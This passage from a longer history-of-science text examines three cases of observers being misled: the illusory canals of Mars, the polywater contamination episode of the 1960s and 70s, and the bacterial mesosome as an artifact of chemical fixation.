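In Experiment 6, Evans and Maunder copied a diagram from Lowell's book. They kept his oases but left out all the canals except three short ones, which they marked faintly. All twenty boys drew canals that were not in the picture, usually by joining the oases with straight lines or arcs. Several drew the lines but not the oases they joined. The three faint canals might have given the boys the idea, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have drawn canals from a picture that had none.

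Experiment 7 makes it unlikely that the boys simply had a general habit of drawing lines. The picture showed the large dark areas of Mars but had no small markings in the bright regions. Nineteen boys copied it from 17 to 35 feet away, the same distances as in Experiment 6, and none drew a canal. The result also counted against the claim by another experimenter, B. W. Lane, that the outlines of the dark areas were enough to make people see canals.

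For experiments 8 to 11, Evans and Maunder used a picture based on one of Schiaparelli's drawings, but they left out all his canals and put in small irregular marks and a few winding ones like rivers. The boys still drew straight lines, and how many they drew depended on where they sat.

| Distance in feet (rounded) | Boys | Canals drawn | Canals per boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 17 | 8 | 26 | 3.25 |
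| 19 | 5 | 16 | 3.20 |
| 23 | 9 | 36 | 4.00 |
| 25 | 3 | 15 | 5.00 |
| 28 | 8 | 21 | 2.63 |
| 33 | 9 | 15 | 1.67 |
| 37 | 11 | 14 | 1.27 |

Sixteen of the boys appear in the table twice because they redrew the picture from a closer seat. The highest average comes from only three boys, so the peak's exact position is uncertain. The decline beyond it is much better supported. The twelve drawings from 23 and 25 feet average more than four canals each, while the twenty from 33 and 37 feet average about one and a half.

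The averages fit the idea that canals come from detail just beyond the limit of clear vision. A boy close to the picture could see that the marks were winding, and a boy at the back could hardly see them at all. A boy in between could tell that something was there and drew it as a line. The results at the front fit this idea less well, because boys at 17 feet still averaged more than three canals, although Evans and Maunder thought at least some of these boys were too near to confuse the details.

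Some boys reproduced fine details of the Martian maps. Two of them, in separate sessions, drew the same canal as double. Three drew the same short canal, which does not seem to be on Schiaparelli's maps, and Evans and Maunder named it "Allen's Canal" after the boy who discovered it. In Experiment 13, the picture had short wavy lines spreading out from where Lowell's oases would have been. One boy drew about eighteen canals, and another drew a fairly accurate version of Lowell's whole system, including the oases.

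Practice increased the effect. After Evans and Maunder moved seven boys from nearer seats to the back row, the seven drew more canals than the boys who had sat there before. Memory can explain part of this, but one of the seven added a canal he had not drawn from his nearer seat. An astronomer who spends years observing Mars gets far more practice than a schoolboy does in two sittings.

### Would real lines have been visible?

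People who draw false lines might still be able to see real ones, so Evans and Maunder also tested the boys with a picture that contained canals. In Experiment 12 they reused Lowell's diagram, this time with its canals but without its oases. Ten of the eleven boys, including all three at about 37 feet, drew the canals strongly and without hesitation. The other boy shaded the whole area. Three boys also added oases that were not there.

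Evans and Maunder based their main argument against the canals on the finding that a person can see a long line much narrower than the smallest visible dot. If Mars had lines like those on the maps, they reasoned, anyone who looked would notice them. Barnard, who had one of the best telescopes in the world, would not have missed them. They therefore took the disagreement among good astronomers over whether the lines were real as evidence against them.

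Two other findings weakened the usual reasons for trusting an observer. The boys who copied the main features most accurately also tended to draw the most canals. Skilled observers notice more of the faint marks and have more to join up, so skill at drawing Mars was no protection against the illusion. The boys also agreed with one another more about the canals than about the broad features that were really in the picture, because their eyes simplified the same marks in the same way. The agreement among astronomers that had impressed the Edinburgh Review could have arisen in the same way, even if none of them had copied another.

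The experiments show that honest observers with good eyesight can see canals where there are none, but not that this happened on Mars. Evans and Maunder chose where to put the small marks, and they drew some of the winding ones running into bays where Schiaparelli had mapped canals, so it is not surprising that some of the boys' lines matched named canals. Only astronomers could find out whether Mars itself had irregular detail in the right places.

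Experiment 12 has a similar gap. The boys saw dark lines on a still sheet of paper, whereas real Martian canals might be much fainter and would appear through moving air. A supporter of the canals could reply that such lines would be visible only from the best sites. Evans and Maunder claimed more than they had shown when they wrote that their results compelled them to declare the canals "non-existent". But their explanation did predict that with a better telescope or steadier air, a real line should become sharper and easier to see, while a false one should break up into irregular pieces.

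### Lowell's replies

Lowell usually answered critics who saw no canals by saying that the air was better at Flagstaff. He also believed that a sensitive eye like Barnard's could detect faint stars and moons, while a different kind, an acute eye, could detect the canals. When Lowell explained this to Schiaparelli in 1904, Schiaparelli said it matched his own experience, since he had never managed to see the faint companion of Sirius. The idea is not absurd, but it let Lowell discount a skilled observer who disagreed with him. Blondlot's claim that some visitors could not see N-rays served the same purpose.

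Lowell tested himself for illusions. *Treading Carefully* (Sheehan, 2019) quotes his account of experiments on the visibility of a wire. He accepted that people sometimes see lines that do not exist, but thought an attentive observer could recognise a false line because it lacked a "sense of reality".

This test failed on Venus. Lowell first saw a pattern of dark spokes there in 1896 and published a retraction in 1902, but in 1903 he used the test to confirm the spokes and withdrew the retraction. Almost nobody outside his observatory saw anything similar, and thick cloud hides the planet's surface. For Venus, he had narrowed his telescope's aperture to between 1.6 and 3 inches, which sends a very thin beam of light into the eye. Such a beam can make the eye's own blood vessels visible as shadows on the retina, and Sheehan and his colleague Tom Dobbins think Lowell probably drew these shadows.

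Lowell's assistant, Andrew Douglass, had run experiments much like those at Greenwich. He looked at artificial planets through a telescope and found that most of the detail he recorded was fictitious. Lowell ordered him to stop because the results cast doubt on the observatory's publications, but later relented. When Lowell tried one of the artificial planets himself, he drew a double line where there was only a shaded area. Douglass wrote privately to Lowell's brother-in-law that Lowell hunted for facts to support his speculations. The brother-in-law showed Lowell the letter, and Lowell dismissed Douglass in July 1901. Douglass had drawn many canals while working under Lowell, but his later drawings of Mars have none.

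### Photographs of the canals

Lowell hoped that photographs would settle the dispute, since critics could not attribute them to an observer's wishful thinking. His assistant Carl Lampland built a planetary camera for the 24-inch telescope, and in 1905 he took pictures that seemed to show some of the canals. The Royal Photographic Society gave him a medal. Lowell announced the result in *First photographs of the canals of Mars*, saying that the canals had written "their own record on a photographic plate". Many people found this convincing. In February 1909 a reviewer for The Spectator thought the photographs had probably answered those who called the lines an optical illusion.

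The camera replaced drawing by hand, but someone still had to decide what the pictures showed. The images were tiny and the emulsion was coarse-grained. Another Lowell assistant, Earl Slipher, later gave the exposure time for Mars as about two seconds, which is long enough for moving air to blur the finest detail. Astronomers disagreed about what they could see, so in 1909 Lowell asked Schiaparelli to judge the pictures.

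Schiaparelli was by then 74, and his eyesight was poor. He ordered a special low-power microscope and spent about two months on the prints. In July he warned Lowell that specks of powder and tiny filaments in the emulsion could look like fine oases and canals. He said that a detail found in several prints from the same negative remained doubtful, because a flaw in the negative would appear in all of them, but that a detail found in prints from two different negatives was almost certainly real. He asked Lowell to number the negatives so that he could tell which prints were related.

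In September, Schiaparelli reached the "very disagreeable" conclusion that much of the detail in the pictures did not belong to Mars. He had found bright lines, often parallel, which he believed were cracks that had formed as the emulsion dried. A crack in a negative would let light through and leave a dark line on the print, just like a canal. He had not yet tested this, but on some prints the lines formed a pattern like Scottish tartan that contradicted every drawing made at a telescope. He had wanted the photographs to succeed, which makes his criticism especially persuasive. Lowell's critics could not use it at the time, because nobody published the letter until a century later.

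### A still night at Meudon

Mars came unusually close to Earth in 1909 and gave astronomers their best view of it in 15 years, according to Drew Ex Machina's *The Best Images of Mars 1909* (2020). Eugène Antoniadi, who directed the Mars observations of the British Astronomical Association, could use the 33-inch telescope at Meudon, near Paris. He was a skilled draughtsman and had drawn many canals himself in the 1890s.

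On 20 September, Antoniadi's first night at the telescope, the air was almost perfectly steady for several hours. McKim (2009) says in *E.-M. Antoniadi, 1870~1944* that Antoniadi thought he was dreaming when he first looked through the eyepiece. He saw an enormous amount of irregular detail and no geometrical network. In a paper that November, which the bookseller Ptak has translated, he stressed that he had held the mottled detail in view "for several consecutive seconds".

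In another passage that Ptak quotes, Antoniadi wrote that a patient observer with a medium-sized telescope would occasionally glimpse straight lines for about a quarter of a second. With a large telescope, the same observer would see a winding, knotted band or the ragged edge of a shaded area in place of each line, and could keep it in view. Douglass had noticed something similar at Flagstaff, where double canals were rare in steady air but common when the image was poor. The Greenwich explanation predicted this, whereas real canals should have been clearest in the best conditions.

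Lowell's supporters replied that small telescopes could show the planet better than large ones. This can be true when the air is unsteady, but it does not explain a night when the large telescope gave a steady image. McKim says that Antoniadi's drawings agreed perfectly with Slipher's photographs from Lowell's own observatory at Flagstaff, while Lowell's drawings of the same part of the planet did not resemble the photographs.

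Antoniadi was also lucky. A dust storm had covered the whole planet that summer, and McKim thinks that freshly fallen dust made some of the small dark patches stand out more than usual. Antoniadi was wrong about some things, too. He thought some of the green tints might be forests, and later supported the idea that plants caused the seasonal changes. His observation was strong evidence against the network of lines, but it did not show that Lowell was wrong about vegetation.

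### The last maps and the spacecraft

Most astronomers outside Flagstaff gradually lost interest in the canals. Airminded's *The canals of Mars, 1962* (2009) gives a rough count of journal articles that mention both Mars and canals. Their share fell from 15 per cent in the 1890s to 8 per cent in the 1910s and about 5 per cent in the 1950s. The count does not separate supporters from critics.

Slipher never stopped believing in the canals. He had joined Lowell as a young man in 1906, and Sheehan finds his drawings of Mars almost indistinguishable from Lowell's. Two of his colleagues at the observatory also accepted the canals, but when they drew Mars they showed only a few diffuse bands and streaks. In 1962, more than half a century after Antoniadi's observations, Slipher published a book of Mars photographs and helped the US Air Force prepare a map for the first spacecraft to the planet.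 The map was covered with canals because he had based it on Lowell's old observations.

Mariner 4 flew past Mars in 1965 and sent back 22 pictures of a planet that looked dead. But TIME's *Is There Life on Mars or Earth* reports that Clyde Tombaugh, the discoverer of Pluto, who had begun his career at Lowell's observatory, matched faint markings on seven of them with canals and oases that he and others had mapped. The astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out that comparable pictures of the Earth showed no sign of roads, dams or cities, so the Mariner pictures could neither prove nor disprove that Mars had life. A 1970 description of Mars, reproduced in ELTE's *Ronca's canal map of Mars (1970)*, still listed canals among the planet's famous markings.

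Astronomers could not properly compare the canals with the Martian surface until Mariner 9 went into orbit around Mars in 1971 and photographed nearly all of it. Sagan and Paul Fox compared the pictures with Lowell's network. According to their 1975 abstract, reprinted in ELTE's *Canal map of Mars (1975)*, a small number of canals may match rift valleys, ridges, chains of craters or straight markings on the surface, but the "vast bulk" match neither the landforms nor the light and dark markings. Astronomers' drawings of the large dark areas were much more accurate. Sagan and other colleagues found that windblown streaks in Syrtis Major, one of the most prominent of these areas, closely followed the shape that astronomers had drawn from Earth.

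This result is worse for the canals than Evans and Maunder or Antoniadi had expected, since they thought most canals had some real, irregular detail behind them. Windblown dust changes the markings on Mars, so a few of the details astronomers saw in the 1890s may have disappeared by 1971, but dust is unlikely to have erased most of a network of well over a hundred lines. The eye's tendency to join up small marks probably explains how the canals began. They multiplied partly because maps showed later observers where to look, and because an employer at Flagstaff expected his assistants to see what he saw.

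## Why did laboratories around the world reproduce polywater?

Researchers who repeated the Soviet experiments on polywater usually reproduced the contamination along with the procedure, so their results did not expose it. The liquid they obtained was thick, stayed liquid far below 0 °C, and was visible in its tube under a microscope.

### A thick liquid in a narrow tube

Nikolai Fedyakin first noticed the liquid in the provincial Soviet city of Kostroma while studying how pure liquids behave in very narrow glass tubes called capillaries. His were about 0.003 millimetres wide inside, according to The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?*. Over about a month, a second column of liquid, about 1.5 millimetres long and denser than the liquid below, appeared at the top of some tubes. Fedyakin published this in 1962. Boris Deryagin, who directed a surface research laboratory in Moscow, then took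 up the work and became its main advocate.

The standard recipe used water vapour, which seemed purer than water that had stood in glass. *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (Rousseau, 1992) describes how the experimenter put freshly drawn capillaries in a closed chamber and kept the vapour slightly below saturation, the point at which it condenses by itself. After a few days, some capillaries contained liquid. When the experimenter let the ordinary water evaporate, a thick residue remained.

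This residue hardened into a glass at about −50 °C and boiled at about 300 °C. It was up to 40 per cent denser than water and evaporated much less readily. Chemists could measure such properties by watching a tiny column through a microscope as they heated or cooled it, but finding out what it contained was harder. The droplets in one such capillary weighed less than 0.1 microgram, according to London South Bank University. The British chemist Brian Pethica and his team confirmed the unusual properties but, Distillations reports, had too little liquid to determine its composition with their instruments. They suspected that silicates had dissolved out of the glass, but hesitated because Deryagin had used quartz, which hardly dissolves in water.

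Deryagin's group also pointed to how clean their apparatus was and knew of no impurity that would explain the liquid's properties. When they distilled it through a zone heated to 700 °C, they got ordinary water, as if the heat had broken up a polymer, a large molecule made of repeated small units. But distilling a dirty solution can also give clean water. These arguments for purity were all indirect, and Lippincott (1971) later noted in *Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials* that the group had not published a complete chemical analysis.

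### A spectrum that matched nothing

Lippincott worked at the University of Maryland, and his 1969 infrared spectrum looked like direct evidence for polywater. Infrared spectroscopy identifies substances by how their molecules vibrate. The atoms in a molecule vibrate as if joined by springs, and each kind of bond has its own frequencies, at which the molecule absorbs infrared light. A chemist shines infrared light through a sample and records which frequencies come out weaker. The resulting pattern of absorption bands gives clues to the bonds and serves as a fingerprint for the substance. Chemists state a band's position as a number of waves per centimetre, which is proportional to its frequency.

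Ordinary water absorbs strongly between about 3,000 and 3,500 per centimetre, where its oxygen-hydrogen bonds stretch. Polywater absorbed little there and had its main absorption bands at 1,595, 1,410 and 1,360. Lippincott's collaborator Robert Stromberg, of the US National Bureau of Standards, had grown the samples, and Lippincott had one of the two microscope spectrometers that existed at the time. They searched roughly 100,000 substances for a match, according to a Slate article by Stromberg's great-nephew.

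They also looked for impurities. Physics Today's *Spectra Suggest Anomalous Water is a Stable Polymer of H2O* reported in September 1969 that the spectra showed no sign of silica gel, oils or greases. The group dismissed the traces of silicon and sodium found with a microprobe, which identifies elements in a tiny spot from the X-rays they give off. Lippincott's group concluded that water molecules had joined into a polymer, either sheets of hexagons or branching chains. In ordinary water, each hydrogen sits close to one oxygen and only weakly attracts another. In the polymer, it would sit midway between two oxygens, in a bond 15 to 25 times as strong as water's usual hydrogen bond.

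Chemists now had an unfamiliar spectrum, a structure that seemed to explain it, and tests that had apparently ruled out contamination. But they had looked for a match among the spectra of single substances, and a library of those may include every ingredient of a mixture without including the mixture's own spectrum. Lippincott's later description of the spectrum as "not associated with any single known compound" was accurate, but it didn't rule out a mixture of known compounds.

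Some chemists suspected at once that the glass was releasing something into the water. As evidence, two groups pointed out to Physics Today that no capillary had produced more than one sample. Lippincott replied that using new tubes had merely been convenient and that he saw no reason why a tube could not be reused.

### Copying the contamination

Polywater was easy enough to make that *Popular Science* published instructions for growing it at home. Stromberg followed the Soviet method closely and found droplets after about 18 hours. According to *Slate*, nearly 100 papers on the subject appeared in 1970.

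The recipe for polywater probably worked better in dirty tubes than in clean ones. Pure water hardly condenses from air that is slightly below saturation, but salt absorbs water from such air. A tube with a trace of salt on its wall could therefore fill while a clean one stayed dry. When researchers then let the ordinary water evaporate, whatever had dissolved in it became more concentrated. In *Polywater*, a report for the Canadian government, Manning, Adams and colleagues (1972) never found liquid in more than 15 per cent of the capillaries in an experiment. If impurities caused the filling, researchers who studied only the full tubes were selecting the contaminated ones.

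Narrow tubes made contamination worse because they have more wall area per unit of volume. This ratio is 2 divided by the tube's radius, so it is 20,000 times higher in a capillary 0.003 millimetres wide than in a drinking glass 6 centimetres wide. A film of dirt too thin to affect a glass of water could turn the contents of the capillary into a strong solution.

Many different impurities would have produced the same odd behaviour. Dissolved material lowers water's freezing point, slows its evaporation and usually makes it denser and thicker. The chemist W. W. Mansfield pointed out in 1971 that most of polywater's physical properties were typical of ordinary salt solutions. This helps explain why laboratories agreed about the liquid even though their samples contained different impurities. Various groups found sodium, silicon, boron and organic material, and one suggested silicone grease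 that had spread across the glass from the joints of the apparatus.

Lippincott learned how persistent contamination could be when an unexpected spectrum appeared in his own laboratory. A search of a commercial library of spectra matched it to sodium trifluoroacetate. His group had used trifluoroacetic acid two years earlier in unrelated work, and enough remained in the laboratory to collect on glass wool exposed to the air.

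An early clue came from Deryagin's own group, which reported in 1965 that acetone, methanol and acetic acid also formed anomalous liquids in capillaries. Acetone molecules cannot form hydrogen bonds with one another, so acetone could not form a structure like the one later proposed for water, but an impurity from the tube could dissolve in any of these liquids. P. A. Christian and L. H. Berka found in 1971 that other liquids without hydrogen bonds also left anomalous residues on silica, and Lippincott counted this among the serious problems for polywater.

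Chemists had made a similar mistake before. In 1747 Ambrose and John Godfrey reported that they had turned water into earth. Antoine Lavoisier showed in 1770 that they had dissolved some of their glass.

### Char, sodium and sweat

Early evidence of contamination came from the Soviet Union, but it appeared in a Russian journal that few Western chemists read. Time's *Doubts about Polywater* relates that Deryagin gave 25 samples to the Institute of Chemical Physics after critics challenged him to let impartial scientists examine his polywater. V. L. Talrose analysed them by mass spectrometry, which sorts charged molecules and fragments by mass. He found lipids and phospholipids, fatty substances common in living things, in amounts comparable to the mass of the polywater itself. Deryagin replied that only those 25 samples were contaminated, which was a weak defence because he had supplied them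 as polywater.

Denis Rousseau began working on polywater at the University of Southern California with the physicist Sergio Porto. They hoped to measure its Raman spectrum, which reveals molecular vibrations through small changes in the frequency of scattered laser light. The laser turned their sample into black char. Water contains only hydrogen and oxygen, so it cannot leave a carbon residue. Supporters had also assigned a strong band at about 620 per centimetre to polywater, but Rousseau and Porto traced it to the quartz of the capillary.

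Chemical analysis gave Rousseau more direct evidence. He had moved to Bell Laboratories, where managers wondered if polywater had seeped into the transatlantic telephone cables, and the analysts there gave his samples priority. He found up to 60 per cent sodium in some specimens, and up to 15 per cent chlorine and 15 per cent sulphate. Rousseau and Porto had found high sodium levels even in material from quartz capillaries. Quartz is made of silicon and oxygen, so most of that sodium must have come from somewhere else.

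In his best-known test, Rousseau played handball, wrung the sweat from his T-shirt into a flask, and measured its infrared spectrum, which closely resembled that of polywater. He inferred that biological organic matter had condensed on the freshly drawn glass. He published the comparison in January 1971, and research on polywater nearly stopped soon afterward.

Sweat has a spectrum similar to polywater's, so it could have produced the bands, but that doesn't show that every sample contained sweat. Other laboratories had found large amounts of silicon or boron. Slate therefore goes too far in saying that sodium lactate, a salt found in sweat, was "entirely responsible" for polywater's properties. That August, Lippincott still thought that nobody had convincingly identified the source of the spectrum.

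### The heavy-water test

Rousseau's heavy-water test could rule out the polymer without identifying the impurity. In heavy water, deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen. Deuterium forms the same bonds but has about twice the mass, so the bonds vibrate more slowly. If two atoms of masses m₁ and m₂ behave like weights on a spring of stiffness k, their frequency is proportional to √(k/μ), where μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂).

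With masses of 16 for oxygen, 1 for hydrogen and 2 for deuterium, the reduced mass μ is 16/17, or 0.94, for an oxygen-hydrogen bond and 32/18, or 1.78, for an oxygen-deuterium bond. The stiffness is the same, so replacing hydrogen with deuterium should lower the frequency by a factor of √(1.78/0.94), about 1.37, moving a band near 1,600 per centimetre to about 1,160. For a hydrogen midway between two oxygens, as Lippincott proposed, the same calculation gives a slightly larger shift, to about 1,150.

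Rousseau made polywater from heavy water, and its infrared spectrum was identical to that of polywater made from ordinary water. The bands therefore did not come from vibrations of water's hydrogen. S. B. Brummer and G. Entine, at Tyco Laboratories in Massachusetts, also found that deuterium did not change the spectrum.

Ordinary hydrogen from damp air or the glass could have replaced the deuterium, as a supporter might have objected. When Manning and colleagues tried heavy water in their own apparatus, they got a mixture of heavy and ordinary water, apparently because the glass had retained some ordinary water. But partial replacement should have left some of the absorption at the lower frequency, and Rousseau saw no change at all.

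Organic salts explain why the bands stayed where they were. In *The spectra of polywater*, Gardiner, Mansfield and Willing (1971) found that polywater resembled mixtures of carbonates and short-chain carboxylates, which are salts of acids such as acetic acid. Sodium lactate is also a carboxylate. In this region, the main bands of these salts come from carbon-oxygen bonds, so changing the hydrogen in the water should hardly affect them.

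The test also answered supporters who, as Rousseau remembered, said that their samples were clean and his were dirty. They could dispute where his sodium came from, but they had identified polywater by its spectrum, and he had shown that water did not produce that spectrum in a sample that had it.

### Cleaning the tubes

If impurities caused polywater, removing them should have prevented it from forming. Gardiner and colleagues suggested that handling the capillaries had introduced carboxylates and carbonates. When they steamed the apparatus thoroughly, no polywater formed. A supporter could have replied that the steam had altered a glass surface needed to make the polymer, so this result was most convincing alongside the chemical analyses and the heavy-water test.

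Washing with liquid water was less effective. Chemists at Battelle, an American research organisation, washed about 500 Pyrex capillaries 15 times, for a week each time, and weighed what came off (*Anomalous Water and Other Polymeric Materials*, 1972). They then used the tubes to make polywater. They also ran the washing procedure without any tubes, as a null test.

| Source of residue | Weight (milligrams) |
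|---|---|
| Washing procedure without tubes | 0.4 |
| First wash | 3.6 |
| Fourteenth wash | 0.3 |
| Fifteenth wash | less than 0.1 |
| First polywater from washed tubes | 0.4 |
| Next seven batches from the same tubes | 0.3 to 1.3 |
| Seven batches from unwashed tubes | 0.5 to 1.4 |

The first batch from the washed tubes weighed no more than the residue left when the chemists ran the procedure without tubes, and it contained similar amounts of every element measured except sodium. Later batches were often heavier, so Lippincott was right that a capillary could be reused, but this did not show that the product was water. The chemists thought vapour was drawing more material out of the glass even after washing. They concluded that most so-called anomalous water consisted of substances from the glass or residues from the water used to make it.

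R. J. Jakobsen, who submitted the Battelle report, had supported polywater until recently. In 1971 he and a colleague reported finding no significant silicon, boron or aluminium in samples from "cleaned" capillaries, and argued that the spectrum required a new form of water. The longer series of washings and analyses led to the opposite conclusion.

### Defence and retraction

Deryagin defended polywater for several years. In 1970 he said that his group had eliminated its earlier organic contamination and that inorganic impurities could not explain all of the liquid's properties. He argued mainly that the liquid kept its properties when distilled, whereas dissolved quartz should stay behind. Manning and colleagues replied that some silicon and boron compounds distil too. Mass spectrometry had also failed to find the heavy fragments expected from a polymer. Deryagin suggested that the polymer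 had broken down completely into single water molecules, but other polymers always left some larger pieces.

Lippincott had doubts even while he supported polywater. "We keep wondering what's the big goof we've been making," he told the *Washington Post* in 1970. In his August 1971 report he listed problems with his interpretation, including the heavy-water result and the impurities other groups had found. He also reported that yields varied greatly between laboratories using the same simple methods, as one would expect if the product depended on accidental contamination. By then he thought it "extremely unlikely" that the material was a polymer of water.

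*Anomalous water* (Physics Today, 1973) reported that Deryagin now agreed with his former opponents that impurities caused the observed properties. At a meeting in Stockholm in 1978, R. M. Pashley argued that roughly one layer of molecules dissolved from a glass surface could explain how readily thin films of water formed on it. Deryagin commented that this might be the right explanation, according to Ninham's *B. V. Derjaguin and J. Theo. G. Overbeek. Their Times, and Ours* (2019).

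### Could chemists have detected the impurities?

Bauer defends the polywater researchers by arguing that the impurities were too small for the methods of the time to detect. This is hard to reconcile with Rousseau's specimens, which were up to 60 per cent sodium, or with Talrose's samples, which contained about equal amounts of fatty material and polywater.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing a high concentration with a large amount. Sixty per cent of a 0.1-microgram droplet is only 0.06 micrograms, which many laboratories could not have measured. Lower concentrations were even harder to detect. The Canadian group made polywater in bulk by passing vapour through porous glass, and the liquid contained only about 0.1 per cent solid material, so the solids in a microgram of it would weigh about a billionth of a gram. Manning and colleagues blamed the length of the controversy largely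 on the lack of good methods for analysing microgram samples.

Bauer's defence is therefore reasonable for Pethica's team and others who had only tiny samples and ordinary equipment, but it fails as a general claim. Talrose and Rousseau found the impurities with methods available at the time, and even Lippincott's microprobe had shown traces of sodium in 1969. Bauer is more convincing when he says the exact nature and source of the contamination remained unclear.

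### Calculations for and against

Many theorists tried to explain polywater's structure before anyone had established its composition. *Structure of "polywater"* (1969) proposed clusters of molecules at the corners of twelve-sided figures, and described the model's features only as "less unattractive" than those of several earlier models.

The chemists L. C. Allen and P. A. Kollman made a more influential case in 1970 using CNDO/2, an approximate quantum-mechanical method that replaces some of the hardest parts of the calculation with values chosen to fit known results. They found that flat rings of water molecules, with each shared hydrogen midway between two oxygens, would be stable and have properties like those of polywater.

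Manning and colleagues showed how such a calculation could mislead. They applied the same method to Lippincott's six-molecule ring and found that forming it released about 157 kilocalories per mole. But the calculation started from molecules whose bonds were already stretched as they would be in the ring. Stretching a normal water molecule that far takes about 30 kilocalories per mole, or 180 for all six, which is more than forming the ring releases. When Manning's group compared Lippincott's ring with six normal water molecules in an ice-like ring, the ice-like ring was more stable by about 70 kilocalories per mole.

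Allen and Kollman withdrew their model in 1971 for three reasons. More rigorous calculations, without the fitted values, gave the symmetrical bonds a much higher energy than ordinary hydrogen bonds. Lippincott's group had been unable to reproduce its Raman spectrum. Deryagin had measured a molecular weight of about 180, equivalent to ten water molecules, which did not fit the model's structure. Allen and Kollman's first calculation had made polywater more believable, but it could only test whether a proposed structure might be stable and could not show that the tubes contained it.

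### Why hadn't ordinary water turned into polywater?

Another theoretical objection applied whatever polywater's structure was. A liquid's vapour pressure measures how readily its molecules escape. When two pure forms of a substance are at the same temperature, the form with the lower vapour pressure is more stable, and molecules tend to pass into it from the other. Polywater had a lower vapour pressure than ordinary water, so if it was pure H₂O, ordinary water should have tended to turn into it.

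In 1969 F. J. Donahoe, of Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, warned in *Nature* that polywater might be "the most dangerous material on Earth". He feared that a small amount could convert the planet's water. Stromberg and others replied that if this were possible, it would already have happened in the countless small cracks in nature. The chemist Joel Hildebrand used the same reasoning to doubt that polywater existed. If silica helped water to change, he could not see why any ordinary water was left after millions of years of contact with it. The physicist Richard Feynman later joked that if polywater existed, some animal would live by drinking water and excreting polywater, using the energy released instead of food.

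Bauer objects that greater stability is not enough, because there must also be a way for one form to change into the other. He is right, though his example mistakenly treats diamond as more stable than graphite, when graphite is more stable under ordinary conditions. The corrected example supports his principle just as well. Diamond lasts because its atoms would have to pass through a high-energy arrangement to become graphite, and at room temperature they almost never do.

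The comparison with diamond is a weak defence of polywater. A high energy barrier keeps diamond from turning into graphite, but the barrier between ordinary water and polywater could not have been high, because Stromberg needed only water vapour, a glass tube and about 18 hours to make it.

Supporters could still suppose that the change required a special surface, such as freshly drawn quartz, which is rare in nature. Manning and colleagues considered whether silica deformed water molecules and so helped them over the barrier. But J. Middlehurst and L. R. Fisher reported making anomalous water on surfaces that contained no silica. If their product was the same substance, silica was not essential, and it became even harder to explain why nobody had found polywater in nature.

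## Can several techniques agree on a structure that does not exist?

The laboratories misled by polywater had followed much the same recipe and so repeated the same contamination. Using quite different techniques should be safer. Philosophers call a result robust if different techniques produce it, and many treat robustness as evidence that the result is real. The dark dots that Hacking described in blood platelets were robust in this sense. The mesosome, a pouch of membrane that electron microscopists saw inside bacteria from 1953 onwards, also seemed robust for a while. Many microbiologists accepted it as part of the cell for more than twenty years, but they now regard it as an artifact of how they prepared the bacteria.

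### Preparing a bacterium for the microscope

Bacteria are so small that a light microscope shows little of what is inside them. An electron microscope can show much more, but it works in a vacuum, which would boil the water out of a living cell, and its beam can pass through only a very thin slice. Microscopists therefore usually began with chemical fixation. They soaked the cells in a reactive chemical, in those years mostly osmium tetroxide, which binds to membranes and holds them in place. Osmium atoms are heavy and scatter electrons, so the membranes also look dark. They then replaced the water in the cells with resin, let it harden and cut the hardened block into thin slices.

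George Chapman and James Hillier described the pouches in 1953 and called them "peripheral bodies". Five years later Antoinette Ryter, Edward Kellenberger and others published an improved osmium recipe that gave reproducible images. In 1960 Philip Fitz-James found a membranous body in the middle of *Bacillus megaterium* and named it the mesosome. Nanninga worked in an electron microscopy laboratory in Amsterdam and recalls these years in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023). The head of the laboratory, Woutera van Iterson, thought the pouches were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells.

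Mesosomes also seemed to play a part in cell division. In 1963 François Jacob, Sydney Brenner and François Cuzin suggested that a bacterium attaches both copies of its DNA to its membrane and separates them by growing new membrane between them. In slices of *Bacillus subtilis*, mesosomes often touched the DNA. Ryter traced them through successive slices and proposed that each mesosome tied the DNA to the membrane and split in two when the DNA had doubled. *Escherichia coli* has no such mesosomes, so its DNA supposedly attached to the membrane directly. Mesosomes were easier to believe in because they seemed to have a function, just as the canals of Mars had been when people thought they were for irrigation.

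### Freezing the cells instead

In 1961 Hans Moor and his colleagues in Zurich introduced freeze-fracture, which needs no fixative. The microscopist freezes living cells, cracks them open in a vacuum and evaporates platinum onto the exposed surface at an angle, so that raised parts cast shadows. The microscopist then cleans the cells away and examines the metal replica in the microscope. Frozen yeast could grow again after thawing, which suggested that freezing had not badly damaged the cells.

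Microscopists disagreed about what the replicas showed. Moor thought the crack ran along one side of a membrane or the other, but in 1966 Daniel Branton argued that it split the membrane down the middle. Nanninga checked this by making replicas of both halves of a fractured sample. To find the same bacterium on both, he printed each replica at about ten square metres, laid the prints on the library floor and walked over them. His results supported Branton. They also gave reason to expect freeze-fracture to reveal mesosomes, because a crack that follows membranes should expose large folds in its path.

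At first the new technique seemed to confirm that mesosomes existed. Nanninga (1968), in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching*, described their surface in some detail and said it differed from the surface of the cell membrane. Freeze-etching is a form of freeze-fracture in which some of the ice evaporates before the sample is coated with platinum. Nanninga froze some cells directly and fixed others with osmium first. He could see that the mesosome lay close to the DNA only in some of the fixed cells.

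Nanninga then changed his mind. In papers from 1969 to 1973, he concluded that mesosomes did not appear in cells he had frozen without fixing. When he fixed the cells with osmium before freezing and cracking them in the same way, mesosomes appeared. The two procedures differed only in the fixation, so fixation was the most likely cause. Woldringh (2023), in *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, remembers the same contrast from when he was a doctoral student in the laboratory, and notes that fixation makes the cell membrane leaky.

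Nanninga says he met disbelief at conferences and sometimes "outspoken hostility". The Amsterdam laboratory was divided too, and Woldringh recalls "emotional and unsolvable discussions" there. Nanninga ended his 1971 paper by advising only "some care" in drawing conclusions about mesosomes from chemically fixed cells. He now says he was softening his real opinion.

### Did osmium create the pouches or reveal them?

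A supporter of mesosomes could have accepted Nanninga's comparison and replied that osmium only made existing pouches easier to see. Similarly, the nucleoid, the region of a bacterium that contains its DNA, is certainly real, but it is often indistinct in frozen, unfixed cells and clearer after fixation.

The nucleoid is only a loose comparison, however, because a mesosome is made of membrane, which a crack can follow, and the nucleoid has no membrane around it. Freeze-fracture had also shown mesosomes in the fixed cells, so it could detect such pouches when they were present. Weber's critics made the same kind of check on their gravitational-wave detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy.

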